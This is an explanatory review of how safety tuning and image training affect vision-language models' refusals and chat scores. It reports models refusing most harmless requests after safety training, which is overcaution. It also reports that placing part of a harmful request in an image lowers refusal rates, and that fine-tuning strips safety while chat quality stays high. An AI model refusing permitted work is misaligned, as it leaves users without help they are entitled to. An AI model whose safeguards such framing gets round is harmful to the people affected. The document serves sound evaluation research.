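With VLGuard, the model refused most of MOSSBench's harmless requests, but its utility average fell by only 1.2 points. On a second model, R1-OneVision, refusals of harmless requests rose from 3.3% to 76.8%, while the utility average rose from 63.1 to 66.0. MSR-Align seemed to barely lower MM-Vet scores, but in this study it nearly tripled LLaVA-CoT's refusals of harmless requests. The MM-Vet result comes from another study that used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

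The average utility score hides losses on some of the individual tests. With VLGuard, LLaVA-CoT gained 20 points on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, but lost an average of 6.5 points on the other four tests. Many VizWiz photographs don't contain the answer, so a model that has learned to decline may gain points there. Think-in-Safety shows the same pattern, with a gain of 17.2 points on VizWiz and an average loss of 4.8 on the other four. A developer who checked each test separately would have seen that something was wrong, but not that the model refused harmless requests.

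The VLGuard result is much worse than Zong's XSTest figures suggest. It would be less surprising if the retest left out the ordinary examples that Zong and colleagues consider essential. SGSA's advantage also depends on the test. Yousaf and colleagues report that its average refusal rate was 15.8 points lower than Think-in-Safety's, but most of that difference comes from MMSafetyAware, and on MOSSBench the difference is 7 points. In MMSafetyAware's published examples, the model has to say whether a sentence is safe, so a wrong "no" could raise the refusal rate even if the model would have helped with the request.

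A safety instruction can make a model refuse harmless requests, even without retraining. According to *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a general safety instruction made Qwen3-VL refuse 40.3% of MOSSBench's harmless requests. The study also tested harmful counterparts of the harmless requests, which helps show whether a model can tell the two apart or has just become more cautious. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) found that a safety instruction made Llama 3.2 Vision refuse more safe requests, and that in unsafe cases the model often refused without giving a useful warning.

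Preference training has the same risk. In tests on Qwen2-VL, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) found that this training can increase refusals of harmless requests. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) is another test designed for this problem in multimodal models.

### Did safety survive image training?

Liu, Shang and colleagues introduce "safety alignment degradation" by citing a comparison from Li and colleagues, in which LLaVA's MT-Bench score fell from 6.57 to 5.92. They then say the problem matters even more for harmful requests. But MT-Bench does not measure safety, and their own results suggest that the drop in chat score and the loss of safety have different causes.

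The irrelevant photograph used in the test that gave 5.92 accounts for only 0.07 of the fall on MT-Bench. But adding an image accounts for nearly all of LLaVA-1.5-13B's unsafe answers on VLSafe. The model gave unsafe answers to 0.7% of the requests as text alone and to 31.8% with the pictures. With a blank image, the rate was 38.5%, so the content of the pictures can't be the main cause. MT-Bench normally runs without pictures, so it would have missed this failure even if its questions had been harmful.

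These figures don't show what image training did to the underlying language model. The paper presents the text-only results as those of the language model, but they appear to come from LLaVA with the picture removed. Isolating the effect of image training requires comparing LLaVA with the original Vicuna.

Zong and colleagues made that comparison, giving both models the same text without an image. They counted an answer as unsafe if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases, and checked the results with Llama Guard, a model trained to classify harmful text. For the AlpacaEval scores, ChatGPT judged answers to 300 questions.

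| Before → after image training | Unsafe XSTest answers, by refusal phrases | Unsafe XSTest answers, by Llama Guard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-7B | 9.5% → 26.5% | 1.5% → 11.0% | 62.5 → 61.5 |
| Vicuna-13B → LLaVA-13B | 5.5% → 10.0% | 1.0% → 1.0% | 63.2 → 63.3 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat → MiniGPT-v2 | 3.0% → 16.5% | 2.0% → 6.5% | 37.0 → 38.7 |

The smaller LLaVA clearly became less safe on both measures, while its chat score fell by only one point. MiniGPT-v2's chat score rose as it became less safe. The evidence that the larger LLaVA became less safe is weak, because Llama Guard showed no change. Image training also made the models less cautious in general. LLaVA-7B answered 91.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 74.0% for Vicuna, and this is an improvement for users who ask such questions.

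Llama Guard also flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's training data as unsafe. Retraining the smaller model without them lowered its unsafe rate, measured by refusal phrases, only from 26.5% to 22.5%, so they can't explain most of the loss of safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points to unfamiliar content as a cause. Its models became much more harmful after training on harmless answers written by people than after training on their own answers to the same questions. Jing and colleagues similarly found that LLaVA's LLaVA-Bench score rose when it trained on answers in its own style. Unfamiliar training answers might therefore damage both chat quality and safety, but a developer can't infer the size of one loss from the other.

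Current models still respond differently when part of a request is in an image. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash 972 requests in two forms, as text alone and with part of the meaning in an image. For harmful requests, the refusal rate was 26 points lower with the image for GPT-5.4 mini and 22 points lower for Gemini 3 Flash. When asked to compare the two forms, the models rated at least 97% of the harmful pairs as having the same intent, so weaker wording is unlikely to explain the difference.

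### Is a chat score a measure of alignment?

An MT-Bench score can rise without any progress on safety, because it is based on people's preferences and people prefer more capable models. MT-Bench is still a reasonable measure of alignment if "alignment" means how well answers match those preferences. People also want assistants that understand what they mean, which matters for safety because an assistant that misreads instructions can do harm by accident.

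In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. They combined 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language into one capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then calculated rank correlations between that score and benchmarks that researchers associate with safety or alignment. They also calculated how those benchmarks correlate with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

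| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.621 | 0.615 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that alignment benchmarks are very similar to capability benchmarks. A company could train a larger model, report a higher MT-Bench score and present it as progress on safety. They call this "safetywashing".

MT-Bench's correlation of 0.787 with the combined capability score is slightly lower than a typical capability benchmark's. The combined score explains 70.8% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks, so a typical one has a correlation of about √0.708, or 0.84, with it. The paper compares MT-Bench's figure with the average correlation between capability benchmarks, 0.675, which makes MT-Bench look more like a capability test than the benchmarks themselves. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a combined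 score contains less noise than a single benchmark and is easier to correlate with. MT-Bench still behaves much like another capability test, while Chatbot Arena's human votes are more distinct.

The correlation covers a mixed set of chat models, ranging in capability from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen to Llama 3 70B. It doesn't show that MT-Bench tracks capability when a developer retrains one model, and the small Vicuna is a counterexample because it scored well on MT-Bench but poorly on MMLU. An MT-Bench score partly reflects capability and partly style, but it doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests.

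Studies of retrained models confirm that a model can score well on chat quality and still be unsafe. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports MT-Bench scores for models that had lost much of their safety training. The lowest was 6.62, about the same as the 6.65 of Llama 2 13B Chat, whose safety training was intact. The retrained models could also give high-quality answers to harmful requests, so their remaining ability made them more dangerous.

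*HonestLLM* (2024) found the opposite when it trained a text model to be more honest. The model did better on a set of safety tests, but its MT-Bench score fell from 7.7 to 7.3. Eighty conversations are too few to reliably establish a drop that small, and the researchers suspect that the judge's prompt was partly responsible. A judge that rewards detail may well score a confident answer higher than one that admits uncertainty.

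### Why a developer needs both scores

The table combines the two scores. Three cells use the LLaVA-Bench (COCO) and VLSafe results from Liu, Shang and colleagues. The fourth shows a hypothetical model that refuses everything, assuming the judge gives each refusal 1 and the reference answers average 9.

| | Few unsafe answers | Many unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Higher chat score | LLaVA-13B with VLGuard: 90.4, 1.1% unsafe | ShareGPT4V: 92.3, 57.1% unsafe |
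| Lower chat score | Refuses everything: 11, 0% unsafe | LLaVA-7B: 79.2, 61.5% unsafe |

ShareGPT4V has the best chat score but gave unsafe answers to more than half of the harmful requests, and the model with the lowest unsafe rate refuses everything. A developer considering both scores would choose LLaVA-13B with VLGuard, but neither score measures how often it refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. Tests such as XSTest measure this. In Zong's study, the model answered 84.0% of the harmless questions on XSTest, about the same as the 85.2% for the original LLaVA-13B.

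Some researchers build both helpfulness and safety into their data or their measure. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) labels the two separately, so a refusal doesn't automatically count as the better answer. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) reports "Joint Success", which requires an answer to be both safe and helpful, so a method that only made the model refuse more would not score well. On this measure, the paper's method raised LLaVA's result on MM-SafetyBench only from 12.3% to 12.8%.

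Safety scores also depend on how researchers define an unsafe answer. On MM-SafetyBench, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL refused only 36.5% of harmful requests, yet Llama Guard classified 86.0% of its answers as harmless. The model may have answered many requests vaguely or with warnings, or Llama Guard may have missed harmful content. Researchers could make the same model look dangerous or fairly safe by reporting only one of these figures.

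The choice of safety benchmark can reverse the result of a comparison. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a Llama model trained on school math problems became less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent. Before claiming that a training method preserved safety, a developer should therefore use more than one safety test and report the refusal rate separately from the rate of harmful answers.
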